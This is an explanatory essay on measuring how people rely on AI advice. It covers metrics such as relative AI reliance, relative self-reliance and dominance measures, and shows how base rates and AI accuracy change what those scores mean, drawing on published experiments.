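Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% of wrong suggestions. People without any AI were still far more accurate on those meals, so the wrong suggestions continued to do harm. Accuracy over all meals did not change significantly. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have added almost five points overall, but overall accuracy rose by only one. Accuracy when the AI was right must therefore have fallen by about five points, from roughly 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected more good advice along with the bad. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis consider this a common gap and recommend that studies give both kinds of error equal attention.

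Because the task had more than two options, participants could reject a wrong suggestion and still answer incorrectly. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by their *need for cognition*, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who saw suggestions and explanations immediately, people high in this trait followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions, while people low in it followed 50%. When the AI was wrong, though, the low group answered correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 8% for the high group. The low group made other mistakes in 38% of cases, compared with 16% for the high group, so its lower over-reliance score did not indicate better judgment.

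Forcing designs also had a cost in popularity. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they liked and trusted least.

### Results since then

Explanations can also affect people differently depending on how much they know about the subject. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had 782 people predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 others judge whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Everyone in the main experiment judged 32 cases under the sequential procedure.

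Wang and Yin showed a control group only the prediction and gave the other groups one of four types of explanation as well. The explanations showed which features matter most to the model, how much each feature contributed to this prediction, similar cases, or changes to the case that would have reversed the prediction. Wang and Yin tested whether each type helped people understand the model, recognize its uncertainty, and trust it in line with its performance. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks, and in the unfamiliar forest task many of the explanations did none of these.

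Later work has mostly confirmed that explanations do not reliably help people tell right advice from wrong. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) reports that people could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change this. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment with 274 people, explanations based on features, examples or both did not improve on advice alone. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

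Casolin and colleagues also describe more encouraging results from five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The studies tested the idea that people follow wrong advice when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance, and people made more use of explanations when good performance paid more. This could explain some of the earlier failures, since people have little reason to check an explanation when doing so takes as much work as solving the original problem.

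Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, seven found that interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five found a negative effect and six found no explicit effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the methods that helped, while explanations based on features or examples generally had no effect. Twenty of the papers tested novices, so these results may not apply to professionals who know the task well.

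### Misled by the AI, or wrong anyway

If participants don't make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice, splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right doesn't show whether the AI misled someone or they would have made the same mistake alone. This is the main flaw of the traditional view. Bansal and colleagues' data have this problem because participants saw the recommendation from the start. The traditional over-reliance score has it even when an experiment records initial decisions, because the score doesn't use them.

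The table shows three users facing the same 40 pieces of wrong advice.

| User | Wrong before the advice | Switched to the wrong answer | Wrong at the end | Over-reliance, all wrong advice | Over-reliance, only where first right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 19 | 0 | 19 | 47.5% | 0% |
| Running example | 12 | 7 | 19 | 47.5% | 25.0% |
| Right on all 40 alone | 0 | 19 | 19 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

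All three users have the same accuracy on wrong advice and the same traditional over-reliance score, but they need different help. The first isn't influenced by the AI at all and can only improve by getting better at the task. The third is an expert whom the AI misleads almost half the time, so a warning that the AI makes mistakes might help.

A comparison group working without AI solves part of the problem. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, on meals where the AI was wrong, people were right 49% of the time without AI and 8% of the time with immediate suggestions. Because the designs were assigned at random, this gap is good evidence that the AI misled many people who would otherwise have been right. In the running example, a similar group without AI would be right on 70% of the 40 cases, compared with the user's 52.5%. The 17.5-point difference equals the 7 wrong switches.

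The match is exact only because nobody in the example improves an answer after seeing wrong advice. In a real experiment, a bad explanation might mislead some people while leading others to notice their own errors, and researchers can learn only the difference between those two numbers from the comparison group. A group average also can't identify whom the AI misled, so it is of little use to a designer who wants to warn those people.

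Asking participants for an initial decision shows whether they first agreed with the AI, but it may also change how they treat its advice. Buçinca and colleagues used it as one of their three forcing designs because they expected people who had already committed to an answer to look harder at an AI that disagreed with them.

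## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Two users can be equally accurate when the AI's advice is wrong, even though the advice misled only one of them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) separate such users because both scores count only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's initial decision. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed the scores, and a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues developed them further. The two papers use the same ratios but define "appropriate reliance" differently.

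### From eight patterns to two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues start from the eight patterns of right and wrong answers and remove the four in which the AI confirms the initial decision. Their 2022 paper explains why with an example. An AI gives right advice in ten cases and wrong advice in ten. A person working alone is right in ten of the twenty, and in eight of those ten the AI is right too. The person can then be right in eight of the ten cases with right advice by never changing an answer. That looks like skill in recognising good advice, but only the two cases where the person was wrong at first test this skill. Similarly, of the ten cases with wrong advice, only the two where the person was right at first test whether they can resist it.

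Four outcomes remain, the correct and incorrect forms of AI reliance and self-reliance. RAIR is the share of good outcomes where only the AI was right at first, and RSR is the share where only the person was:

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Both scores are 0.75 in the running example.

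The 2023 paper calls the pair of scores the *appropriateness of reliance* and plots it as a point in a square, with RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical axis. A person who makes the right choice in every disagreement is in the top right corner. Someone who never changes an answer is in the top left corner (RAIR 0, RSR 1), and someone who always adopts the AI's answer is in the bottom right corner (RAIR 1, RSR 0). People who switch at random fall, on average, on the diagonal between the last two corners. For example, switching at random in 30% of disagreements gives a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7.

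Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach the top right corner, because some AI errors have no pattern that a person could notice. They also expect RSR to be easier to raise than RAIR. A person who receives wrong advice after a right answer has already solved the case, whereas a person who receives right advice after a wrong answer has just failed at it. As people get better at the task, they make fewer initial mistakes, and the remaining ones tend to be on the hardest cases, so their RAIR can fall.

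### When a pair of scores counts as appropriate

Judging whether a point in the square represents appropriate reliance requires a further criterion. The 2022 paper compares each score with chance, which it sets at 0.5 because the task had two options. It treats a RAIR below 0.5 as under-reliance, an RSR below 0.5 as over-reliance, and reliance as appropriate if both scores are above 0.5. The 2023 paper calls reliance appropriate only if it produces complementary performance, although it allows that legal or ethical goals could require other levels.

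These two definitions can disagree in either direction. The table applies them to the 200 cases of the running example.

| User | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Appropriate in 2022 | Appropriate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.75 | 0.75 | 84.5% | yes | yes |
| Switches rarely but chooses well (22 of 48, 27 of 28) | 0.46 | 0.96 | 80.5% | no | yes |
| Barely better than a coin toss (25 of 48, 15 of 28) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 76.0% | yes | no |
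| Always follows the AI | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80.0% | no | no |

A threshold of 0.5 is the right benchmark only for someone who tosses a fair coin in every disagreement. A person who switches at random 30% of the time is also guessing, but has an expected RSR of 0.7. Chance performance covers the whole diagonal where RAIR and RSR sum to 1, but the 2022 definition treats only the midpoint as chance.

The 2023 definition has a problem of its own. Schemmer and colleagues write the condition for complementary performance as

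RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA,

where IA is the number of cases in which only the person was right at first and CA the number in which only the AI was right. In the running example, the user keeps 21 right answers that the AI would have got wrong and misses 12 that it got right, so the condition holds. But it only tests whether the person with advice is more accurate than the AI. Complementary performance also requires the person to be more accurate with advice than without it, which adds a second condition:

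RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA.

The user also meets the second condition, with 36 corrections and 7 new mistakes. Without this condition, a person who is more accurate than the AI and ignores all its advice would count as showing complementary performance.

### What the hotel-review experiment shows

Schemmer and colleagues first used the scores in their hotel-review experiment. They analysed 199 of the 200 participants, excluding one who failed a check. The AI was 86% accurate at telling genuine reviews from deceptive ones, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time, which affects what the scores mean outside the experiment. Participants practised on two reviews with feedback, then judged the 16 main reviews without feedback. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

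The table compares participants who saw only the AI's prediction with those who also saw the influential words highlighted.

| | Prediction only | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (switched when the AI was right) | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR (kept own answer when the AI was wrong) | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (100% − RSR) | 28.13% | 30.55% |
| Accuracy alone | 55.50% | 53.85% |
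| Accuracy with advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The difference in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the difference in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). Neither group reached complementary performance.

In the third row of the table, participants without highlighting switched in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong, so the correctness of the advice made almost no difference to them. Their RSR was almost 72% because they rarely switched at all. This contradicts Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion from the RSR that these participants were largely able to recognise wrong advice.

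Participants' accuracy supports this explanation. Working alone, they were 5.5 points more accurate than the AI on these reviews. Switching at random in 29% of disagreements should reduce their accuracy by about 29% of that gap, or 1.6 points, and it fell by 1.56 points.

With highlighting, the gap between the rates of switching to right advice and to wrong advice grew from 1.5 to 8.3 points. Schemmer and colleagues argue that highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly. But RSR did fall by 2.4 points, and a non-significant fall is weak evidence that nothing changed. They also did not test the growth in the gap. If RAIR and RSR varied independently, their test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 6 points for that growth, which was only 6.9 points.

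The change in accuracy is better evidence. People with highlighting gained 2.45 points from the advice and people without it lost 1.56, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Participants working alone were more accurate than the AI, so switching more often at random would have lowered their accuracy. The gain therefore suggests that highlighting helped them choose when to switch. But the gain was small, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

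The 2023 paper also fits a statistical model that includes trust and confidence, in which the effect of highlighting on RAIR is significant only at the 10% level. People who reported more trust in the AI had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, and the two effects were almost the same size. People who trusted the AI more therefore switched more often, but showed no sign of better judgment about when to switch.

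The role of confidence is less clear. According to the paper's text, highlighting increased people's confidence after they saw the advice, but the results table lists a larger average increase without highlighting (0.19) than with it (0.06). The sign of the reported test statistic agrees with the text, so the two averages may be swapped in the table.

### A score for discrimination

The comparison of the two switching rates can serve as a score in its own right. Subtracting the rate of switching to wrong advice from the rate of switching to right advice gives

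discrimination score = RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1.

The score is 0 for anyone who switches at random, however often, and 1 for someone who chooses correctly in every disagreement. A negative score means the person follows wrong advice more often than right advice. In the square, the score is how far a point lies above the diagonal. The user in the running example scores 0.50, and the hotel-review participants scored 0.01 without highlighting and 0.08 with it. Medical statisticians call the same calculation Youden's index and use it to judge how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones.

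Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, explains why a single rate is misleading. An operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker catches all of them but also raises many false alarms. The theory separates the operator's ability to tell aircraft from noise (*sensitivity*) from their readiness to report one (the *criterion*). When a person disagrees with an AI, the "signal" is that the AI is right, so RAIR is the hit rate and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate.

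The theory assumes that each disagreement gives the person some impression of how likely the AI is to be right, and that the person switches when this impression is strong enough. If the impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread whether the AI is right or wrong, sensitivity is

d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is minus half the sum of the same two terms. A criterion of 0 means no leaning either way, and a positive one means that the person leans towards their own answer.

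For the user in the running example, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d′ is 1.35 and the criterion is 0. In the hotel-review experiment, the group averages give a d′ of 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it. The criterion falls from 0.56 to 0.40, so people who saw highlighting were also somewhat more willing to switch.

RAIR + RSR − 1 is easier to calculate than d′ and doesn't depend on the shape of any distribution, but it does not fully separate ability from readiness to switch. Suppose the user in the running example became much more cautious, with a criterion of 1, while d′ stayed at 1.35. The user would then switch in 37% of disagreements when the AI was right and 5% when it was wrong, and the discrimination score would drop from 0.50 to 0.33. A researcher comparing a cautious group with a bold one should therefore calculate d′ as well. But d′ is infinite if either rate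 is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens when a person has only a few relevant cases.

A low discrimination score also doesn't have to mean low accuracy. Someone who follows the AI in all 200 cases of the running example scores 0 but is right 80% of the time, while the barely-better-than-random user in the earlier table scores 0.06 and is right only 76% of the time. People who can't tell good advice from bad can do better by always following whichever is more accurate, the AI or their own judgment.

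### Few cases, no cases and averages

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR. At least one study therefore reports RAIR without RSR, and RAIR alone cannot distinguish better judgment from more switching. The original papers are a more reliable source for the formulas, because the review's appendix prints the same sum as the numerator and denominator of RSR, which would give everyone a score of 1.

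Both scores can rest on very few decisions. Of the 200 cases in the running example, only 28 count towards RSR and 48 towards RAIR. The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 87% for RSR, based on 21 right refusals out of 28, and about 61% to 85% for RAIR. Most experiments give each person far fewer cases. If participants in the hotel-review experiment were equally accurate on the reviews the AI got right and wrong, each had about four cases for each score, so one changed decision would move a person's score by about 25 percentage points.

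Some people have no relevant cases, which leaves a score undefined. Suppose an AI is right in 18 of 20 cases, and each participant is right 70% of the time when working alone, with errors unrelated to the AI's. The chance that a participant is wrong on both cases that the AI gets wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In a study of 200 such people, about 18 would have no RSR. Leaving them out removes people who happened to do badly on those cases, and giving them a score of 0 or 1 records behaviour that nobody observed. It is better to design the study so that the AI makes enough errors on cases people can solve, although this makes the AI look less accurate than it is.

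Researchers also have to choose between averaging each person's scores and pooling everyone's decisions. This choice can determine whether people appear able to tell right advice from wrong. The table shows two invented users who both lack this ability. The weaker one switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements and the stronger one in 20%.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
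|---|---|---|
| Weaker user | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Stronger user | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Average of the two users | 40% | 40% |
| All decisions pooled | 26 of 50 (52%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Pooling the two users' cases gives a discrimination score of 0.22, although each user's own score is 0. The weaker user faces more cases where only the AI is right and also switches more often, so most of the pooled switches are to correct advice. This helps the organisation's results, because the person who needs more help takes more of it, but it doesn't mean that either user can judge whether a particular piece of advice is right. The average of the individual scores is a better measure of that ability, preferably estimated with a statistical model that gives less weight to people with few cases.

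The hotel-review figures suggest that this matters in practice. With about four relevant reviews of each kind per person, the published averages for the group with highlighting imply an accuracy gain of less than one point, but accuracy rose by 2.45 points. Pooled rates may have differed from the averages, or some participants may have corrected answers that the AI had wrongly confirmed.

### Measures that keep the cases of agreement

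The dominance measures that Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023 use all the cases, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Campagner and colleagues extend these measures in their 2026 paper, building on a framework outlined in *Assessing appropriate reliance* (Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues, 2024). They object that RAIR and RSR are hard to interpret, because each is a rate within a subset of cases, and that the subsets are small.

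Their two measures of bias compare the odds of a bad response to advice with the odds of a good one. Automation bias does this for wrong advice, and *self-anchoring bias*, which Cabitza and colleagues called conservatism bias in earlier work, does it for right advice. *Dominance strength* is the share of all recommendations after which the person changed their answer. *Dominance orientation* is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by the total number of changes.

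| Measure | Calculation in the running example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | (7/193) / (21/179) | 0.31 |
| Self-anchoring bias | (12/188) / (36/164) | 0.29 |
| Dominance strength | 43/200 | 0.22 |
| Dominance orientation | (36 − 7)/43 | 0.67 |

Both biases are well below 1, so the user usually handles right and wrong advice well. Automation bias is 0 when RSR is 1, equals 1 when RSR is 0.5 and grows without limit as RSR approaches 0. Campagner and colleagues write that it equals 1 when RSR is 0, which doesn't match their formula. When most cases involve agreement, automation bias is close to (1 − RSR)/RSR, which is 0.33 here. Self-anchoring bias depends on RAIR in the same way.

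The agreement cases contain no information about how people respond to contradiction, so including them does not make the odds ratios more precise than RSR, although Campagner and colleagues argue that it should. In the running example, the usual approximation gives a standard error of 0.45 for the logarithm of automation bias, which uses all 200 cases, and 0.44 for the logarithm of the simple ratio of 7 wrong switches to 21 right refusals, which uses only 28.

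A positive dominance orientation also isn't evidence that a person can recognise good advice. In the running example, a user who switched at random would have an orientation of 0.26, because the AI is right in 48 of the 76 disagreements.

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, AAAI-26) applies the bias measures to six medical tasks, including finding knee injuries on MRI scans, fractures on X-rays and bleeding in videos of the gut. More than 300 clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI (simulated in most tasks), and then gave a final diagnosis. The paper defines misuse as switching to a wrong answer and disuse as rejecting right advice, and reports the biases as logarithms. Its pooled figures differ slightly between the text and a table, with automation bias between 0.16 and 0.22 and self-anchoring bias between 1.8 and 2.0. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse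 was the more common problem and that over-reliance has received too much of the attention.

That conclusion fits the data, but both biases partly reflect how rarely the clinicians switched, which was in only 28% of disagreements. Anyone who switched at random that often would have an automation bias of about 0.39 and a self-anchoring bias of about 2.6, because they would reject most of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The clinicians did better than this on both measures, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. Simply telling them to trust the AI more would probably lower their self-anchoring bias but raise their automation bias.

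Both papers also propose a single score for appropriate reliance:

appropriate reliance = (right switches + right refusals + right answers reached after both were wrong + confirmed right answers with higher confidence + confirmed wrong answers with lower confidence) / all cases.

The last two terms add cases where the person and the AI agreed and the person kept the answer. A case counts as appropriate trust if the AI confirms a right answer and the person becomes more confident, and as appropriate distrust if the AI confirms a wrong answer and the person becomes less confident. These terms are meant to fill a gap in RAIR and RSR, which ignore the effect of advice that confirms a mistake.

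However, the score depends heavily on those changes in confidence. In the running example, the right switches and refusals alone give 57/200, or 0.285. If the user's confidence moved in the right direction in all 124 cases of agreement, the score would rise to 0.905. A user who made the right choice in all 76 disagreements but never changed in confidence would score 0.38, even though 94% of the final answers would be right. Someone who starts with the highest possible confidence in an easy case can't become more confident, so the case counts against them.

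Two published scores for the same study of heart recordings (ECGs) differ widely: the AAAI-26 paper gives 0.17, and Campagner and colleagues give 0.52. Most of the difference may come from how each counts cases where the clinician and the AI agreed at first. Campagner and colleagues' other figures imply that such cases made up about 77% of the total, and that in about 13% the clinicians correctly switched to the AI's answer or correctly kept their own. Counting half the agreement cases as appropriate would give 0.52, and counting very few would give something near 0.17.

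Campagner and colleagues also correct the score for chance. Their *appropriate influence* compares it with its expected value if the person's and the AI's answers were independent and confidence were equally likely to rise or fall. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the X-ray study, in which seven orthopaedists judged 12 images, automation bias was 0.19 and self-anchoring bias 0.20. The RSR and RAIR were therefore each a little over 0.8, which is high discrimination, although the estimates are uncertain with so few doctors and images. Yet appropriate influence was −0.22, worse than chance. In the MRI study, it was −0.59. The 12 radiologists in that study did use the AI poorly, accepting only about one in seven of the correct recommendations that contradicted them, but a negative score alone would not distinguish them from the orthopaedists.

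The AAAI-26 paper recommends the appropriate-reliance score for system design, clinical training and regulatory approval, with grades from "insufficient" (below 0.2) to "excellent" (0.6 and above). The user in the running example would be graded "poor" if their confidence never changed, and the user who handled every disagreement correctly would be graded only "fair". A hospital could raise these grades by persuading staff to report more confidence whenever the AI agreed with them, even if no diagnosis changed.

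## How base rates change what the scores mean

Fixed grades work only if a score means the same thing in every hospital. RAIR and RSR scores can mean different things in different hospitals, because they measure only how a person handles disagreements with the AI. The effect of those disagreements on accuracy also depends on the base rates: how often the AI errs, how often the person errs, how much their errors overlap, and how common each true answer is.

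### From the two scores to final accuracy

In a two-option task where nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, a final decision can be right for three reasons. Either the person and the AI were both right from the start, or only the AI was right and the person switched, or only the person was right and kept their answer. Therefore

final accuracy = both right + RAIR × only AI right + RSR × only person right,

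where "both right", "only AI right" and "only person right" are shares of all cases. In the running example, this is 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.14 = 0.845.

The AI's own accuracy is the share both get right plus the share only the AI gets right. Subtracting it from final accuracy leaves

final accuracy − AI accuracy = RSR × only person right − (1 − RAIR) × only AI right.

The person with advice beats the AI alone only if RSR × only person right is larger than (1 − RAIR) × only AI right. That is, the person must avoid the AI's mistakes in more cases than they reject its correct advice. This is Schemmer and colleagues' condition for complementary performance.

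Now suppose the same user gets a better AI that is right in 95% of cases. The user alone is still right 70% of the time, the user's and the AI's errors are still unrelated, and RAIR and RSR are still 0.75.

| | 80% accurate AI | 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112 | 133 |
| Only the user right | 28 | 7 |
| Only the AI right | 48 | 57 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 3 |
| AI mistakes the user avoids | 21 | 5.25 |
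| Right advice the user turns down | 12 | 14.25 |
| Final accuracy | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 95.0% |

(The fractions are averages over many repetitions.) The better AI raises the user's final accuracy by six points, but the user is now 4.5 points less accurate than the AI working alone. Even an RSR of 1 would not close that gap, because only 7 cases remain in which the user can correct the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, a 2026 paper on the conditions for human-AI synergy, calls these relatively uncommon situations "broken leg" cases. The name comes from an old example in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. With an RSR of 0.75, the user would need a RAIR above 0.91 to beat this AI.

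If errors are independent and both scores are 0.75, this user outperforms both the AI and their own unaided judgment when the AI's accuracy is between about 44% and 87.5%. Below that range, the AI's advice causes more mistakes than it corrects. Above it, the user wrongly overrides the AI more often than they correct it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar range from a mathematical model of how people combine AI advice with what they know. In that model, too, weak AI can make people less accurate, and a very strong AI is more accurate alone than with a person. The range narrows as the overlap between the AI and the person grows.

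Final accuracy depends on how often the user and the AI are wrong on the same cases. If the user in the running example is still 70% accurate and the AI 80%, but both are wrong in 30 cases instead of 12, then only the AI is right in 30 cases and only the user in 10. With both scores at 0.75, final accuracy is 80%, the same as the AI alone. If the two were never wrong on the same case, the same scores would give 87.5%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) expresses this overlap as the correlation between the user's and the AI's errors and describes high correlation as shared blind spots. A study that reports RAIR, RSR and both accuracies still leaves out this correlation, but readers who know the four counts can calculate it.

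The identity may also help to explain a broader pattern. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, and complementary performance was more likely when people were more accurate than the AI. Many people in the experiments on advice lean towards their own answers. Suppose someone does so but judges well when to switch, with a RAIR of 0.4 and an RSR of 0.9. If they are right 70% of the time alone and errors are independent, they achieve complementary performance with any AI between 37% and 78% accurate. That range extends 33 points below their own accuracy but only eight points above it.

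### When always following is the best policy

Some users know how accurate they and the AI are overall but can't tell which individual answers are wrong. All they can choose is how often to switch when they disagree. If they switch at a rate *s*, whether or not the AI is right, RAIR is *s* and RSR is 1 − *s*. The identity then becomes

final accuracy = person's accuracy + *s* × (AI accuracy − person's accuracy).

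Whenever the AI is more accurate than the user, the best choice is *s* = 1, which means always following the AI. This gives the user an RSR of 0, the lowest possible score, and, with the 80% accurate AI, 80% accuracy. If the user instead trusted their own judgment in half of the disagreements, their RSR would rise to 0.5 but their accuracy would fall to 75%. Comparing the user with a rational decision-maker would reveal this decline, which RSR alone would present as an improvement.

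Users who can partly tell right advice from wrong face a milder version of the same problem. The user in the running example has a sensitivity d′ of 1.35 and can choose how readily to switch. The table shows the choice that makes the most of this sensitivity with each AI, assuming that the signal detection model holds and that errors are independent.

| | 80% accurate AI | 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
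| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 63% | 89% |
| Best RAIR | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Best RSR | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Final accuracy with the best choice | 85.1% | 95.3% |
| Final accuracy with both scores at 0.75 | 84.5% | 90.5% |

When the user and the better AI disagree, the odds are about eight to one that the AI is right. The user should keep their own answer only when their impression is strong enough to outweigh those odds, which is rare. An RSR of 0.19 is therefore the best use of the user's unchanged ability, even though it looks like serious over-reliance. If RSR falls after a hospital installs a better AI, a researcher can't conclude that the staff have become careless. The gain from having a person involved is also tiny, at 0.3 percentage points over the AI alone.

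### The range of accuracy at each agreement rate

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) instead approach base rates through the agreement rate, the share of an AI's recommendations that a person accepts. They ask which final accuracies are possible at a given agreement rate in concurrent tasks with two options.

In their main example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases, and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations and overrides 3. If the three overrides are the AI's three mistakes, the person gets everything right. If the AI was right in all three overridden cases, the person also accepts its three mistakes and ends up with 40%. Accuracy at this agreement rate can therefore range from 40% to 100%, and a person who picks the overrides at random can expect 58%.

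The table applies their formulas to other agreement rates with the same AI.

| Agreement rate | Lowest accuracy | Expected at random | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A person who agrees with this AI 40% of the time or less cannot be more accurate than it. Each override of a wrong recommendation gains one right answer and each override of a right one loses one, so a person beats the AI only if more than half of their overrides are justified. The AI makes only 3 mistakes in 10 cases, so if a person overrides it 6 or more times, at most half of those overrides can be justified. In general, a person can beat an AI only if their agreement rate is higher than twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. For a 90% accurate AI, that threshold is 80%, so a person who overrides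 more than a fifth of its advice is certain to be less accurate than the AI.

Schoeffer and colleagues use *over-reliance* for an agreement rate above the AI's accuracy and *under-reliance* for one below it. *Over-reliance* already has several other meanings. The user in the running example over-relies by this definition, because they agree with an 80% accurate AI in 83.5% of cases, yet they are right more often than the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues note that complementary performance remains possible with over-reliance but not with under-reliance beyond the threshold.

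Schoeffer and colleagues also call an agreement rate equal to the AI's accuracy the optimal level. It is optimal only for someone who can pick out every mistake, because that is the one agreement rate at which 100% accuracy is possible. For someone who can't tell right advice from wrong, accuracy in the random column keeps rising until the agreement rate reaches 100%. This matters for a study they reanalyse, in which Liu and colleagues compared static with interactive explanations. Participants agreed with a roughly 67% accurate AI in 86% to 88% of cases and were right in about 61%. Their choices were no better than random, so they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI even more. Schoeffer and colleagues instead conclude that they over-relied.

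Schoeffer and colleagues' own experiment shows the same problem. Explanations that highlighted gendered features lowered the agreement rate from 59.6% to 56.5%, which is closer to the AI's accuracy of 57.1%, but final accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.0%.

### Testing the quality score Q

Two people with the same agreement rate can choose their overrides well or badly. To capture this, Schoeffer and colleagues define a *quality of reliance*, Q, which shows where a person's accuracy lies in the possible range. A Q of 1 is the highest accuracy possible at that agreement rate, and a Q of 0 is the lowest. For agreement rates above the AI's accuracy, the formula is

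Q = (final accuracy + 100% − AI accuracy − agreement rate) / (2 × (100% − agreement rate)).

The user in the running example could have ended up anywhere from 63.5% to 96.5% and reached 84.5%, which gives a Q of 0.64.

Schoeffer and colleagues' formula for Q includes the AI's accuracy. This contradicts their claim that Q depends only on the agreement rate and the final accuracy, from which they conclude that readers can compare Q across studies with different AI systems. In the static-explanation group of Liu and colleagues' study, the agreement rate was 85.9% and the final accuracy was 61.5%. With the AI's actual accuracy of 67.4%, Q is 0.29. If the AI had been right in 60% of cases and the other two figures had stayed the same, Q would be 0.55.

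The score for guessing also changes with the AI's accuracy. If a person accepts advice at random, at a rate higher than the AI's accuracy, the formula gives an expected Q of 1 minus the AI's accuracy, which is 0.3 for a 70% accurate AI. If the same person rejected most of the advice at random, the expected Q would be 0.7. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad can therefore more than double their quality score by rejecting most of a good AI's advice, even though this lowers their accuracy.

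Base rates affect Schoeffer and colleagues' one comparison across studies. They find Q values of 0.22 and 0.29 for Liu and colleagues' participants and 0.50 to 0.53 for their own, and suggest that differences in the tasks or participants could explain the gap. The expected Q for guessing is about 0.33 in Liu and colleagues' study and 0.43 in Schoeffer and colleagues' study, so some of the gap comes from the AI systems' accuracy alone. A simpler comparison is how often participants accepted right and wrong advice. With static explanations, Liu and colleagues' participants accepted 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones. Without explanations, Schoeffer and colleagues' participants accepted 67% and 50%. A real difference remains, although some of it may come from participants who would have given the right answer without the AI.

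The warning about luck applies to any comparison with the AI's accuracy, because a person who copies almost every recommendation needs only a few lucky overrides to appear to complement the AI. If the AI is right in 7 of 10 decisions, a person who overrides three recommendations at random has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. In 100 decisions with a 60% accurate AI, a person who overrides five recommendations at random and accepts the other 95 has a 31% chance.

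### Experiments with better and worse AI

These calculations hold a person's behaviour constant while the AI changes. In practice, people respond to how good the AI is, but experiments that varied its accuracy have produced conflicting results about how well people do this.

The most favourable result comes from Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. They asked 132 online participants to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. They trained the same image-recognition network for three lengths of time, so that one version was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant worked with one version. Participants saw its suggestions and confidence next to the photograph in three quarters of the trials, and learned the right answer after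 every trial.

People were more accurate with the AI than without it in all three groups, including the group whose AI was less accurate than they were. The gain grew with the AI's accuracy. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared the results with an upper limit that counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right. This limit is the accuracy the identity gives when RAIR and RSR both equal 1. Participants came close to the limit with every version of the AI.

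Few other tasks give people such good conditions for deciding when to rely on an AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues note that nearly everybody is an expert at recognising everyday objects, so participants knew when they were unsure. Participants also had to state their confidence each time, and they learned about the AI from immediate feedback.

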